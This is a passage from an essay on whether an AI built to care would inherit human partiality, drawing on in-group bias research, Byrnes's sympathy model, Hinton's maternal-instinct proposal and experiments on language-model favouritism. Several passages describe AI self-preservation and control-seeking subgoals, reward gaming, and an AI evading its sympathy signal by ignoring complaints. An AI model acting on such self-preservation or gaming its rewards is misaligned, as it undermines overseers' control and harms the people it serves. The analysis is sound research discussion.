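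Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the two preferences separately. To measure altruism, they asked people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. To measure parochialism, they asked people to divide money between an insider and an outsider, keeping none for themselves. A weakly parochial person gives the insider as much as possible and pays little attention to the outsider. A strongly parochial person gives up some of the insider's money to leave the outsider further behind.

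In the German and American samples, more altruistic people were less parochial, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. In the largest category, with 43% of all measurements, people were generous and treated insiders and outsiders equally. Strong parochialism was rare, with about 94% of measurements falling into four categories without it.

Caring people may harm outsiders mainly because they lack a peaceful way to help insiders. Böhm and colleagues asked 193 supporters of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 to either keep their money or put it into a pool that helped their own side and hurt the other. More altruistic fans contributed more, as did more parochial ones. The team then ran the experiment with 425 American Democrats and Republicans, who were also offered a second pool that helped their own side without hurting anyone, as in De Dreu's oxytocin experiment.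 Altruism predicted contributions to the harmless pool about four times as strongly as to the harmful one.

### People who give to strangers

Some people donate a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites an estimate that more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States did so between 2001 and 2022. Psychologists study these donors to learn how far human concern can extend.

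One way to measure this is social discounting, the decline in generosity as the recipient becomes more distant. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* gives the usual formula:

v = V₀/(1 + kN)

Here N is social distance, from 1 for someone like a spouse or child to 100 for a stranger. v is how much a person would give up for the recipient, V₀ is that amount before discounting for distance, and k is how steeply generosity falls with distance. If V₀ is $80, a man with a k of 0.05 would give up about $76 for his wife but only $13 for a stranger. With a k of 0.005, he would give up almost $80 for his wife and $53 for the stranger.

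In *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism*, Vekaria, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2017) found that kidney donors had unusually shallow social discounting curves. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* explains that this means donors' generosity falls only slightly with social distance. The study also asked the people closest to donors about their relationships and found no sign that strangers were benefiting at their expense.

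Donors seem to be sensitive to suffering. Abigail Marsh and colleagues reported in 2014 that the right amygdala was larger in 19 donors than in 20 other people and responded more strongly to frightened faces. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people in a preregistered study. The donors agreed more strongly that we should help everyone impartially, but they were no more willing to harm one person for a greater good. People can therefore have wide concern for others without the willingness to sacrifice individuals that Takamatsu found in people with less concern for victims.

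It is less clear whether other people could become like this. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, traced donors' generosity to how their brains represent the value of other people's welfare. Training in loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well, did not make participants more generous and only made the choices feel harder.

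These studies show that a person can care intensely about strangers without neglecting friends. But much of the work comes from Marsh's group at Georgetown University, and donors are too rare and self-selected to represent people in general. The strangers in the experiments were also not enemies. The discounting formula cannot represent hostility, because v stays above zero at any distance, so it gives no evidence of how a donor would treat someone who threatened her child.

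### Shared child-rearing

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy proposes that human sympathy evolved through shared childcare, an explanation that doesn't involve war. She argues that our ancestors' children needed more food and attention than a mother could provide, so grandmothers, siblings, fathers and others helped to raise them. Other great ape mothers, by contrast, rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. Human babies who could tell what their helpers were feeling, and could appeal to them, were more likely to survive. Over many generations, this would have favoured people who were good at understanding others and eager to share with them.

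*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that researchers still debate whether conflict between groups drove human cooperation, and lists shared child-rearing among the rival explanations. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested the child-rearing explanation, which Hrdy proposed, by giving 15 primate species, including humans, a chance to provide food for their group. The species in which mothers had the most help with their young were the most generous. This is better evidence than a story about human prehistory alone, but 15 species is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

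Even if Hrdy is right, shared care may produce sympathy only within the group. Meerkats share the care of pups, yet dominant females kill the pups of subordinates. Burkart's experiment measured generosity only toward group members. Hrdy's account therefore explains human sympathy without appealing to war, but it doesn't show that sympathy would naturally extend to everyone.

### Competition, scarcity and threat

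Competition can make a carer dangerous to outsiders without changing how he feels about them. When a ward can gain only what an outsider loses, even a carer who values outsiders 90% as much as his wards will take the resource for his ward. A fight over something scarce is therefore not in itself evidence of hatred.

Competition may also create hostility, though the evidence is thin. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags, but the staff had encouraged the rivalry. At a camp in 1953, the boys had made friends before Sherif divided them, and he couldn't get them to fight.

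The evidence on scarcity is mostly about fighting rather than hostility. Choi and Bowles cite research that identifies natural disasters and periodic shortages as the strongest correlates of warfare among foragers, but this correlation doesn't show that scarcity causes warfare.

Perceived threat is the best-supported explanation for why care for one's own group sometimes comes with hostility to outsiders. Brewer describes a study by Duckitt and Mphuthing of Black South Africans around the end of apartheid. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but not toward English-speaking whites. Similarly, in Gilead and Liberman's experiments, thoughts of caregiving increased bias only after a reminder of danger.

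Two further studies by Böhm and colleagues suggest that the effect is modest. They asked 236 Americans to divide money between members of opposing groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. People were more parochial when they saw more conflict between the groups, but by only 0.14 standard deviations. In Ethiopia, the team studied 111 Nyangatom, who regularly fight deadly battles with their neighbours. Those living near the border had been involved in more violence than those living far from it. They were also more generous to their own people, but no more parochial. Almost everyone, 100 of the 111, was weakly parochial toward a hostile neighbouring group, meaning that they ignored its interests when dividing money but would not make their own people poorer to hurt it.

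Threat reliably makes people put insiders first, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes them want outsiders to suffer for its own sake. Threat can still lead to attacks, because harming a dangerous outsider protects insiders. Brewer points out that the threat doesn't have to be real, and that political leaders can exaggerate it to win support.

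## Would an AI built to care inherit the partiality?

An AI has no hormones, relatives or history of war with its neighbours. If partiality comes from those things, an AI built to care might not be partial. But if it comes from caring itself, or from the methods engineers would use to produce caring, the AI would probably be partial too. The answer also depends heavily on whom the AI is supposed to care for, and the main proposals are often vague about this.

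### Mothers, guardrails and family trust

Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and he doubts people can dominate such systems for long. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports that Hinton called a mother and her baby our only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton also thought most AI mothers would choose to keep their maternal instincts because they wouldn't want us to die.

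It isn't clear who "us" is. Rogelberg writes of AI that cares for its human users, while The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes the aim as protecting humanity. Hinton spoke of AI mothers in the plural, and each could care for a different group of people. He hopes that countries will cooperate, since all of them want AI to support people rather than replace them. But two countries could share that goal and still each build an AI mother that puts its own citizens first.

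Hinton repeated the idea in 2026. After he spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York, cognitive scientists argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a prediction tool, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In October he spoke at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts an obedient assistant with a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby. By then Hinton was questioning whether the protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, as EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports. Even an AI that wanted to keep its maternal drive might change whom it counts as its children.

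Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Hinton on LinkedIn in August 2025. He called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which engineers build in the goals a system can pursue and the guardrails on how it pursues them. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. Simpler rules would stop a robot from running people over or waving a kitchen knife near them. These guardrails apply to humans in general, and the simpler rules protect a passer-by as well as the robot's owner. Submission is harder to extend to everyone, because two people can give opposite orders.

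LeCun also pointed out that parental drives spill over to other species. Humans and many other animals are inclined to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. The dolphin that adopted a calf of another species and the reed warblers that feed cuckoos are examples. But these outsiders are all young and helpless. A mother mouse's care doesn't extend to the strange male at her nest. An AI that responded to helplessness might likewise neglect adults who seem able to cope, and the spillover wouldn't stop it from attacking those who look dangerous.

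*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a passage on an earlier design of LeCun's, which suggests motivating empathy by making a machine feel good when it perceives joy in "nearby humans". Taken literally, this reward gives no weight to anyone who isn't nearby. The machine could also increase its reward by seeking out cheerful people and avoiding miserable ones.

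The 2023 post on recreating the caring drive proposes an experiment in which an AI agent in a simulated world would first earn reward for its own survival. A weaker "baby" agent would then appear beside it, and all reward would now depend on how long the baby survived. If the agent began to behave like a mother, researchers would look for the part of the network responsible and try to redirect it from the baby to people.

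This reward gives every other agent in the simulation a weight of zero. If food were scarce, training would favour mothers that took it from other agents. If some agents attacked babies, training would favour mothers that killed those agents first. These habits might remain if researchers then made humanity the object of care instead of the baby. Researchers could reduce the risk by making food plentiful, or by also rewarding the mother for the survival of the other agents.

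A strategy named Supertrust reverses Hinton's roles, so that humans are the parents and the AI is their child. Designers would build family trust into the AI during its main training, before any later instruction, so that it becomes fiercely protective of humanity as a whole. However, the AI is also supposed to resist bad actors, who are presumably human, so it would have opponents among the people it protects.

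*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also treats today's AI as a child. It recommends giving systems a sense of self and empathy early, while people can still control them, so that they become benevolent toward humans and society of their own accord. As with Supertrust, the group to be cared for is very broad, and a plan that benefits society may still harm some of its members.

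### Byrnes's model of sympathy

Steven Byrnes has worked out in much more detail how a reward for caring might operate. He set out his model of the human version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In this model, evolution built a set of reward circuits into the hypothalamus and brainstem, while most of the rest of the brain learns from experience. The learned part knows about bosses, bicycles and divorce. The innate part understands none of this, so it needs some other way to find out that another person is happy or in pain. Byrnes suggests that it works roughly like this:

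1. Simple cues, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person". With experience, merely thinking about someone switches it on too.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. The innate circuit then treats any feeling that is still active in the brain as the other person's pleasure or displeasure.
3. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether that feeling is good or bad news. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and his suffering is unpleasant. For an enemy, the signs are reversed.
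4. A brief burst of arousal, which reflects how important the person seems, makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

Byrnes gives no equation, but a rough version would be

R = d × s × m × f

where R is the reward and f is how the other person seems to feel, from −10 for agony to +10 for delight. The detector, d, is 1 if the brain registers a person and 0 if it doesn't. The friend-or-enemy setting, s, is +1 or −1 here, although in Byrnes's model it varies by degrees. The multiplier, m, is how important the person seems.

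Suppose that Ana is driving to work when a cyclist falls and hurts himself, so that f is −8. Her reaction depends on who he is and whether she notices him as a person:

| What Ana sees | d | s | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an obstacle in the road | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| A neighbour she likes | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Her boss, whom she likes equally | 1 | +1 | 2 | −16 |
| The man who burgled her house | 1 | −1 | 2 | +16 |

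The comparison between a neighbour and a boss comes from Byrnes. Both can be friends, but dealings with a boss feel more important, so the boss's feelings have a stronger effect. In the last row, importance also strengthens Ana's pleasure at the burglar's pain.

Multiplying d, s and m gives the weight of the other person's welfare in Ana's motivation. It is 0 for the obstacle, 0.5 for the neighbour, 2 for the boss and −2 for the burglar. One circuit can therefore produce selectivity, priority and hostility, depending on which part of it varies. A machine with a copy of the whole circuit could also produce all three.

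In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes names the circuit's different effects. Sympathy Reward makes us want our friends to be happy, and Schadenfreude Reward makes us want our enemies to suffer. When the other person is thinking about us, the same circuit makes us want a friend's approval (Approval Reward) or want to pick a fight with an enemy (Provocation Reward).

How outsiders fare depends largely on what turns someone into an enemy. Byrnes attributes this mostly to other instincts, but he suggests that we may come to see people as friends when we associate them with good things, and perhaps as enemies when we associate them with bad ones. If so, caring about one person could create hostility toward another, and more care could create more hostility. Suppose a boy at school bullies Ana's daughter. The girl's misery makes Ana miserable through the sympathy circuit, and Ana comes to associate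 the boy with that feeling and see him more as an enemy. Even after he has left the school and can no longer hurt anyone, she may be pleased to hear that he is unhappy.

Nobody has shown that the brain works this way. Byrnes calls this part of his account speculative and oversimplified at best, and he doesn't know which neurons store the friend-or-enemy setting. He also found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to make a hated rat suffer. The male mice that pressed a lever to reach a weaker male come close to showing this, but they may have enjoyed the fighting rather than the other mouse's distress. The football fans and political party supporters who paid to reduce their rivals' winnings fit a negative setting better, although an ordinary wish to come out ahead would also explain their behaviour.

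### Ignoring and reclassifying people who suffer

*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can miss someone who is suffering. We may not be thinking about him. We may think about him without registering him as a person, for example by looking at his deformities instead of his face. We may see him as an enemy, or we may see him as unimportant. Or we may wrongly believe he is doing well.

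These mistakes are sometimes motivated. A friend's suffering is unpleasant, and helping him is only one way to end the unpleasantness. Ana's reward is −4 when her neighbour falls off his bicycle. It rises to 0 if she looks away and thinks about something else, or if she persuades herself that he isn't really hurt. It rises to +4 if she decides that he was reckless and deserved it, and comes to see him as an enemy. Hating him therefore gives her more reward than ignoring him, and neither requires her to stop the car and help.

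Byrnes thinks people use all these strategies. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that we enjoy thinking of ourselves as compassionate, because other people admire compassion. He also cites anxiety, which draws our attention back to the problem, as well as love and a general interest in other people.

An engineer who gave an AI only the sympathy reward would leave out these counterweights. The AI might also have more ways to look away than a person does. It could choose which messages to open, or summarise a thousand complaints as a single number that no longer triggers its detector. This would harm wards as well as outsiders, but outsiders are easier to ignore because they are less likely to keep writing. It would help to base the reward on how people actually are rather than how they seem to the AI, but nobody can measure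 that directly.

Sympathy can harm outsiders even when it works as intended. Byrnes notes that someone who is too eager to make one person feel better may harm someone else in the process, and he regards this as the main truth in Paul Bloom's book against empathy. The students who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list put her ahead of other people they had nothing against.

### Why an AI might inherit partiality

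If designers copied the human mechanism, the AI could inherit partiality directly. The friend-or-enemy setting would be the easiest part to control, and Byrnes suggests fixing it permanently at "friend". The detector and the multiplier are harder to remove. A system needs some way to tell whose feelings count, and every detector makes mistakes. It also can't attend equally to eight billion people, so something has to set priorities. Copying the mechanism is therefore more likely to make the AI overlook some people and prioritize others than to make it hostile.

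An AI could also learn partiality from human writing. Language models learn by predicting text, and a great deal of text is about people who love their families and would do anything to protect them. One reader of the 2023 post suggested that designers could transfer the whole pattern of parental behaviour by instructing a language model to love and protect all humans as a parent loves a child. But that pattern includes the father who threatens a teacher over his son's marks and the mother who lies to the police. The instruction tells the model to protect all humans instead of one child, but it doesn't remove anything else the model associates with parents.

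However, human writing also contains a lot about caring for strangers, including nurses' codes of conduct, the parable of the Good Samaritan and a good deal of moral philosophy. As Gopnik observes, many religious traditions teach that we make moral progress by extending the care we give our families to people in general. A model trained on this writing could learn partial or impartial care, or learn both and switch between them depending on the situation. How today's models behave has to be tested, because reasoning about their training data can't settle it.

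Training may also reward an AI for serving one party. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, in which a machine infers a person's goal from her behavior and adopts it as its own. Stanford researchers used this method in the 2000s to teach a model helicopter stunts by observing expert pilots. Christian sees something like care in the method because the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one.

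A machine that learns one person's goals and acts on them cares only for that person. Suppose a woman regularly parks across her neighbour's drive because it is closer to her door. A machine that has learned her goals by watching her will park there too. It gives the neighbour's welfare the same weight she does, so it will be considerate if she is. If she hates him, it may adopt her hostility as a goal, even though it has no hostile drive of its own.

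Most chatbots learn instead from human ratings. Christian traces the method to a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, which took about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. To train language models, companies pay people to compare pairs of answers, then build a reward model that predicts their preferences. Christian describes the result as the answer a focus group would approve of most, which makes it a democratic kind of care, "for better or worse".

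A panel of raters is less partial than a single user, but it judges only the answers it is shown. Suppose a user wants help writing to the council to oppose a homeless shelter on his street. The AI could write a persuasive letter, or it could write an equally persuasive one and add a note about what the shelter's residents would lose. If the raters find the note irritating, training will discourage it. The residents have no say because none of them is in the conversation or on the panel. But raters can object to an answer that would clearly hurt someone, and companies can ask them to look for this, so outsiders' interests can still affect the training.

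Competition between companies could also favour partiality. Customers may prefer an assistant that gets them the cheaper flat or the earlier appointment to one that considers everyone else in the queue. If such assistants sell better, companies will build more of them. Although an AI has no genes, sales would then select for partiality somewhat as natural selection does in animals.

### Why it might not

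The simplest argument against an AI inheriting this partiality is that it has no kin, so Hamilton's rule gives it no reason to prefer one person to another. LeCun (2019) argues similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and therefore lacks the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others.

Hinton's argument about subgoals partly answers this. A system without a survival instinct may still protect itself, because it can't achieve much if someone switches it off. Something similar applies to partiality. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping one patient alive, and the hospital has one donated liver. The AI could seek that liver without any instinct against the other patients, because its goal leaves them out. An AI's lack of an evolutionary past is thus a much better reason to expect no hostility than to expect no selectivity.

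A more practical argument is that engineers could write a reward function that gives everyone the same weight, whereas natural selection never favoured equal concern for everyone. The virgin mice looked after pups without attacking intruders, and the people who donated kidneys to strangers did not neglect their friends. These cases give some reason to think engineers can build an AI that cares without hostility.

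However, a reward doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. Christian describes a robot football system from the 1990s that earned a small reward for taking possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate its paddle beside the ball and take possession many times a second. The economist Joshua Gans made a similar mistake when he paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began to force-feed him water, so a reward for caring for him made him suffer. Such mistakes don't especially favour insiders, but they mean that equal weights in a programmer's code don't guarantee equal treatment.

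An AI might also fail to inherit partiality because it had not inherited care. Human kindness probably spread because it helped our ancestors form alliances and raise children. Other traits could have helped with some of this, such as a reputation for honesty or being easy for others to understand. An AI trained to cooperate with people might acquire one of these instead, and have no concern for anyone. Or its kindness might be inconsistent at first, so that it cared about people it saw on camera but not people it had only read about. If it later noticed the inconsistency, it might extend its concern to everyone, as some people do when they reflect on how little they give to charity, or it might stop caring about anyone.

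### In-group, out-group or neither

Some researchers hope that AIs could acquire social instincts as our ancestors did, by living together. Byrnes has questioned whether those instincts would extend to humans. If many AIs shared a simulated world, had similar powers and benefited from cooperating, they might well come to care about one another. Their reward function would need some way to recognise another AI, probably through a messy collection of overlapping cues. When the AIs later met humans, they might treat them as members of the group, as members of a rival group or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes thought it impossible to predict which.

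In the equation, how the AI feels about humans depends on the values d and s take when it encounters one. If d is 1, the AI cares about us when s is positive and wants us to suffer when s is negative. If d is 0, our welfare matters no more to it than the welfare of bacteria matters to us. Being neither in-group nor out-group can still be dangerous, as in Byrnes's example of people who run factory farms, whose social instincts don't apply to the animals at all.

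Another researcher replied that AIs would probably train in simulations with realistic human characters, and that it would be odd if they then failed to recognise real humans as thinking beings. People readily see minds in animals and even in objects. This makes it less likely that an AI would overlook us completely. But recognising that someone has a mind doesn't entail caring about them, since even a con artist has to be very good at understanding what his victim thinks and feels.

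Engineers could avoid some of this uncertainty by building the detector themselves. Byrnes expects that ordinary machine learning could produce one that responds to human faces and speech. It would work well for people in the same room as a robot. But an AI that works in an office would encounter most outsiders as names in an email or rows in a spreadsheet, with no face or voice to trigger the detector.

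### How the answer changes with the ward

Even a system that cares perfectly for its wards can be disastrous for everyone else, so the choice of ward matters a great deal. Suppose that a river is about to burst its banks and an AI that controls the floodgates has to flood one of four places. On its user's farm, people would lose 10 units of welfare. At a warehouse owned by the company that sells the AI, they would lose 8. On a farm across the border, they would lose 5. In a nearby wetland no people would lose anything, but the animals there would lose 20. If the AI gives no weight to anyone except its wards, this is where it would be willing to send the water:

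| The AI's ward | Acceptable places to flood |
|---|---|
| The user | The warehouse, the foreign farm or the wetland |
| The company | The user's farm, the foreign farm or the wetland |
| The nation | The foreign farm or the wetland |
| All humans | The wetland |
| All sentient beings | The foreign farm |

Giving everyone else a weight of 0.1 would considerably improve the outcomes in the first two rows. The AI's own ward is safe whichever option it picks, so it would then choose the foreign farm, where the loss is smallest. A small positive weight helps outsiders a great deal when their interests don't conflict with the ward's.

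If an AI cares for only one user, everyone else is an outsider, but people often want this partiality. We expect a lawyer to take her client's side. That works fairly well in court because the other party usually has a lawyer too, and a judge enforces the rules. A tenant with no AI is in a worse position than a party in court if his landlord has a very capable one.

If the AI's ward is a company, the user can become an outsider. An assistant that cared about its maker might steer a customer toward the more expensive product, or keep him talking when he would be better off sleeping. A company has no feelings, so nothing corresponds to f in the equation. Designers would have to replace f with something like profit, or have the AI care about particular people, such as the owners.

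Of the five choices, a national AI is most like the groups in studies of human conflict, so the evidence about threat in human groups seems most relevant to it. It would have a clear out-group and, in many cases, a real rivalry. If two countries each built one, each system would have reason to regard the other as a danger to the people in its care, even if neither wanted to harm foreigners.

When the ward is all of humanity, no human is an outsider, and most of the worry about attacks on strangers disappears. But an AI that cares about all humans still has to decide between their conflicting interests. It also matters whether the AI cares about each person or about humanity as a whole. Christian recalls E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a Machine feeds, houses and entertains everyone. Babies who look likely to grow too strong are killed soon after birth, because an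 athlete would never be happy with the life the Machine provides. Those babies are human, so they are nominally wards, but their deaths serve a system of care designed for everyone else.

Some outsiders remain even then, including animals and perhaps other AIs. Caring for all sentient beings would include them, but then the detector would have to recognise sentience, which nobody knows how to do reliably. According to Byrnes, an AI that missed some sentient beings would be indifferent to their suffering, while one that saw feelings where there were none might spend resources on making teddy bears happy. His real-life example of the second mistake is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Insects are a harder case, because people disagree about whether they feel anything.

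Impartiality on this scale would also have drawbacks for humans. In the flood example, the AI spares the wetland and ruins a family's farm. Animals are so numerous that if their welfare counted nearly as much as ours, such decisions might often go against us. Byrnes leans toward an AI that cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, but animals would still depend on human goodwill, as they do now.

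## Do today's language models take sides?

Researchers have tested language models for partiality in two main ways. They assign a model to a group and see whether it favours the other members, or they have it work for one person and see how everyone else fares. Neither method measures caring directly. A model may favour someone because it imitates the partiality of people in its training text, because the wording of the task suggests that it should take sides, or because training rewarded it for pleasing whoever it talks to.

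### Writing about "us" and "them"

The simplest test is to have a model write sentences about "us" and "them" and count how many are positive or negative. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues did this in a 2025 study. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* reports that the models' sentences were about as warm toward the in-group and as hostile toward the out-group as people's are on average. In messages people had typed to chatbots, a sentence about "us" was 86% more likely to be positive than one about "them", while a sentence about "them" was 158% more likely to be negative.

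Chatbots that companies had adjusted using human ratings were less hostile to the out-group than models without this training. Models that the researchers trained further on partisan writing became about five times more hostile. This looks like imitation, because the hostility changed with the training text and the models had nobody to care for. Writing something hostile about an out-group is also very different from harming someone.

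### Groups with meaningless names

People tend to give more to their own group even when researchers form the groups on trivial grounds, as in the experiments Brewer cites. The psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced this method, called the minimal-group design, around 1970. The groups have no shared past and nothing to fight over, so anyone who gives more to an insider is responding to the label alone.

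Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether 64 AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, would favor insiders. Each agent was a copy of the model that played one character and made that character's decisions. It chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the first option gave the insider 18 points and the outsider 6, and the seventh gave each of them 12.

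When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was about 6.9, close to the middle. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, it fell to 4.2, which gives the insider about 15 points and the outsider about 9. In a version where every 2 points for the insider took 4 from the outsider, the average was 4.7. Where 4 points for the insider took only 2 from the outsider, it was 2.8. The agents favoured insiders less when doing so harmed outsiders more, which suggests that outsiders' points still counted for something. Every gain for the insider meant a loss for the outsider, so the experiment could not detect hostility.

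The bias disappeared when the researchers described everyone in the other group as human, and returned when they led the agents to doubt that description. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn from human writing to favour their own side, and separately learn a norm of protecting humans, which applies only while the model believes it is dealing with a human.

The favouritism may have a simpler explanation in the instructions. The instructions described each agent as a pupil at a boarding school, and one agent gave rewarding "my classmate" as the reason for its choice. An agent can play a loyal schoolchild without caring about other pupils. The instructions also said that each agent's final result would depend on how the others divided their points. In Yamagishi's theory of human favouritism, people favour insiders when they expect something back, and this sentence gave the agents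 a reason to expect it.

Messi Lee, an independent researcher in Seoul, also reported a human-like minimal-group bias in language models in a 2026 paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI*. As in Wang's experiment, the agents gave away points they could not have kept. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether being able to keep points affects the bias, using 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each simulated society contained eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself.

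Twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favoured insiders in the free version, typically by about 6 points. In the costly version, the gap shrank to about 2 points. The agents were still somewhat partial, but much less than the free version suggested.

Small changes to the wording also had large effects. The free version included a sentence reminding agents that they would receive nothing either way. More than half of the answers gave all ten points to one recipient with this sentence, but only a quarter did after Chen deleted it. A model asked to choose between two strangers who differ only in their team's name may treat the question as an invitation to support its team.

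Some models refuse to do the task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave a minimal-group task to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With no assigned personality, the model refused in up to 24% of trials. In the same version of the task, it refused only about 2% of the time when the instructions gave it either an agreeable or a disagreeable personality. An average of the remaining answers would not show that the model often objected to dividing points by group at all.

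### Copying what the group does

In human groups, loyalty usually grows with time spent together. Chen let the agents divide points for ten rounds, then tested them again with the costly task. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, these rounds widened the gap between insiders and outsiders by roughly 3.5 to 8 points. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's label but hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds.

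This could be a sign of attachment to the group, or the agents could be copying what they had seen. To find out, Chen scripted three kinds of history. In the first, each group favoured its own members. In the second, everyone divided the points equally. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the outsiders. All three used the costly task. Each number below is the insider's share of the ten points minus the outsider's, so a negative number means that the agent favoured the outsider.

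| Model | Label alone, free task | Label alone, costly task | Each group favoured itself | Everyone shared equally | Own group favoured outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

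All 18 models favoured outsiders after watching their own group do so. A parent who watched her relatives give their food to the neighbours' children would not normally start putting those children ahead of her own. GPT-6 Astra seemed completely impartial when the agents created their own history, because it began by sharing equally and then had only equal sharing to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders much more than favouritism toward insiders, so training can apparently make a model reluctant to favour its own group.

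Most models also responded to how individuals behaved. Chen gave them a history in which one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. When the other group mistreated the agents, favouritism rose in some models and fell in others.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed preference for their own group. The scripted histories support this well. The exact numbers are less reliable, because rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini and some other models. The game also didn't let agents spend points to reduce someone else's points, so it could not show whether any of them were hostile.

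### Trusting insiders

Small preferences can build up when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran simulations with 20 agents in two groups named Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, do nothing much, criticise it or gossip about someone else. Each agent rated its trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. For example, a compliment raised the score by 0.15 and criticism lowered it by the same amount.

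Lee tested six fairly small models. When the group labels were hidden, the agents trusted both groups equally. When they could see the labels, all six models came to trust insiders more than outsiders, by 0.014 to 0.100. Llama 3.1, for instance, complimented insiders about 12 percentage points more often and gave outsiders more neutral responses. No model criticised or gossiped more.

Trust in outsiders still grew over time, but more slowly. With Falcon 3, average trust was about 0.67 when the labels were hidden. Showing the labels left trust in insiders at 0.67 but reduced trust in outsiders to 0.62. Outsiders were trusted less, although no agent did anything nasty. In the terms used earlier, this looks like priority.

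People often fight over scarce things, so Lee ran another version in which agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns. Bias did not increase significantly in any model, and with Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062. The trust scores depend partly on the rules of the simulation, because a compliment raised trust on both sides and the agents could see their scores. The difference in how often agents complimented each group is more direct evidence about the models. The simulation provides little evidence about care, because nobody in it needed help or protection.

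A model may also adopt insiders' answers more readily. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions with one correct answer. Each model first saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. In a 1990 experiment on people, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so the models favoured insiders much less than people did.

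The researchers then added one participant who gave the right answer. When this participant was an outsider, the models followed their own group's mistake 21.4% of the time, more often than before. Asking the models to reason step by step halved how often they followed wrong answers when there were no groups, to 6.7%. With step-by-step reasoning, whether the wrong answers came from insiders or outsiders also no longer made a significant difference on average. The models seem to have been using group membership as a shortcut for choosing whose answer to follow.

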